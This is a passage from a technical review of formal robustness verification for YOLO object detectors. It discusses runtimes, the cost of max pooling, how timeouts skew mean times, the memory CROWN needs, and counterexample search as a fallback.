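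Sampling time hardly depends on the radius, because a random image takes the same time to process however strong the noise is. For YOLO11x, Liu and colleagues report 147 seconds at a radius of 1/255 and 142 seconds at 2/255.

Much of the method's runtime also goes to work other than running the network. The method used 27 times fewer images than the million-image baseline but was only four to ten times faster. The NMS check takes only 4.9 seconds per object. Much of the remaining non-network time may go to comparing thousands of outputs that each contain about two million numbers.

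### The price of max pooling

Pooling layers have no parameters at all, yet they had a larger effect on running time than anything else Brückner and colleagues varied in the architecture. For a window of 2 × 2 values, max pooling amounts to three pairwise comparisons, each of the form

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

so every window can add three unstable ReLUs. Average pooling adds none.

With a contrast change of 0.01, the verifier proved both versions of YOLOv3-tiny robust on all 50 images. The mean time was 3.3 seconds with average pooling and 215 seconds with max pooling. With a brightness change of 0.1, the mean time was 20 seconds with average pooling and 970 seconds with max pooling.

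For horizontal blur of 0.01, the factor was only about four. The effect therefore depends on the perturbation. Blur this weak may leave few windows in which the position of the largest value can change.

### What an average time means

The initial attack or the first round of bound propagation settles many queries. The rest may take thousands of times longer or exceed the time limit, so the average time depends heavily on how unfinished queries are counted.

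For the max-pooling network with a brightness change of 0.5, the verifier found counterexamples for five images and timed out on the other 45, with a reported mean of 1,620 seconds. The timeouts, at 1,800 seconds each, account for 81,000 of the 81,020 seconds in total, so the five counterexamples took about four seconds each. The mean therefore depends mostly on the time limit. With a limit of five minutes, the verdicts would have been the same and the mean would have been 270 seconds.

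Elboher and colleagues report a mean time of 2.73 seconds for their 680 digit queries, but 257 of those queries ended as "unknown". If each of the 257 had run for the full five minutes, the mean over all 680 would be at least 113 seconds. A mean of 2.73 seconds leaves room for only six such timeouts. Either the average leaves out the unfinished queries, or the verifier gave up early on most of them.

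A separate measurement covered only the five smallest and five largest perturbation sizes and excluded queries that exceeded the time limit, which were less than 12% of the total. The remaining queries averaged 0.011 seconds for a proof and 0.0052 seconds for a counterexample. The paper concludes that both kinds of verdict are "highly efficient". I don't think the numbers support that, because choosing extreme perturbation sizes and removing timeouts both favour easy queries. If 10% of the queries had timed out and been counted at the full time limit, the mean would have been about 30 seconds.

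Their comparison with the interval method of Cohen and colleagues has another problem. They report about 0.0001 seconds for the operation-by-operation IoU bound and 0.011 seconds for the exact one, almost regardless of how the method bounds the network. But Cohen and colleagues found that nearly all the time is spent on the network, so these times probably cover only the final IoU calculation. If so, they don't show how much slower the appended layers are.

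Papers would be more informative if they reported how many queries finish within one second, ten seconds, a minute and so on, because the time limit would then affect only where the list stops.

A mean that includes timeouts is useful for planning, though, because timeouts also use computing time. The LARD test set has more than 10,000 runway images. At 191 seconds each, checking 10,000 of them for a brightness change of 0.1 with the larger YOLOv3-tiny network would take about 22 days on one machine. Each image can be checked independently, so 22 machines could finish in about a day. That seems acceptable for an aircraft system, which is verified before deployment.

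### How much memory a full-size image needs

CROWN's linear bound for a neuron has one coefficient for every pixel value. For a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, with four bytes per coefficient, one bound takes

640 × 640 × 3 × 4 bytes = 4.9 MB

For a million neurons, that makes 4.9 TB, and twice as much if the verifier stores both a lower and an upper bound.

Liu and colleagues give no derivation for their estimate of more than 5,000 GB, but it is close to this calculation. The estimate can't apply to IBP, which stores two numbers per neuron and so needs only 8 MB for a million neurons. However, IBP's intervals were too wide even for the small one-box networks.

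A million neurons is also a low estimate. The first layer of the original YOLOv3 alone has 13.1 million at this resolution, because it applies 32 filters at every pixel.

However, a verifier can save memory by processing the neurons in batches. It can carry the bounds for one batch back to the pixels, keep the resulting interval for each neuron, and delete the coefficients before starting the next batch. A 32 GB GPU could hold the coefficients for about 6,500 neurons, so a million neurons would need at least 154 batches. With 1,000 neurons per batch, the memory falls to 4.9 GB and the number of batches rises to 1,000. The total arithmetic stays roughly the same, but the batches run one after another instead of in parallel.

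Real batches would have to be smaller because, on the way back to the pixels, the coefficients pass through layers that have more values than the image. At YOLOv3's first layer, a single bound has 13.1 million coefficients and takes 52 MB of memory.

Convolutions reduce the memory that some bounds need. A neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so its bound has only 27 nonzero coefficients and fits in 108 bytes. The patch grows with every layer, and deep in the network it can cover most of the image. If the perturbation only changes the brightness, the final bound is a function of one number instead of 1.2 million, although the verifier still has to carry the coefficients through all the layers in between.

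CROWN can run with less memory than such estimates suggest. Full-length bounds for all the runway network's hidden neurons would take 722 GB, but Cohen and colleagues ran CROWN on it with 64 GB. Their software must have avoided storing all these bounds at once.

Time is probably the more serious obstacle. Carrying one neuron's bound back through the network takes very roughly as much arithmetic as running the network on one image. The million-image baseline of Liu and colleagues took 7 to 10 minutes on eight GPUs, so one round of bounds for a million neurons might take about as long, or a few times longer if their times are per object. Tens of millions of neurons would take hours. Branch and bound might then have to repeat much of this work for every branch, and nobody knows how many branches a full-size YOLO would need.

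### Searching for counterexamples instead

*ROSAR* (2024) deals with YOLOX, a single-stage detector, on sonar images of the seabed. The researchers judged a formal proof infeasible for a network of this kind. They specified the properties the detector should satisfy, as they would for verification, but then used attacks to search for counterexamples and retrained the detector on those.

An attack uses much less memory than CROWN. At each step, it computes how one number, such as the score of the correct box, changes with each pixel value. For a 640 × 640 colour image, that is a single list of 1,228,800 values, or 4.9 MB, whereas CROWN needs such a list for every neuron it bounds. The attack that Liu and colleagues ran took 20 steps per object.

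When the search finds nothing, though, the verdict is still "unknown", even for the retrained detector.
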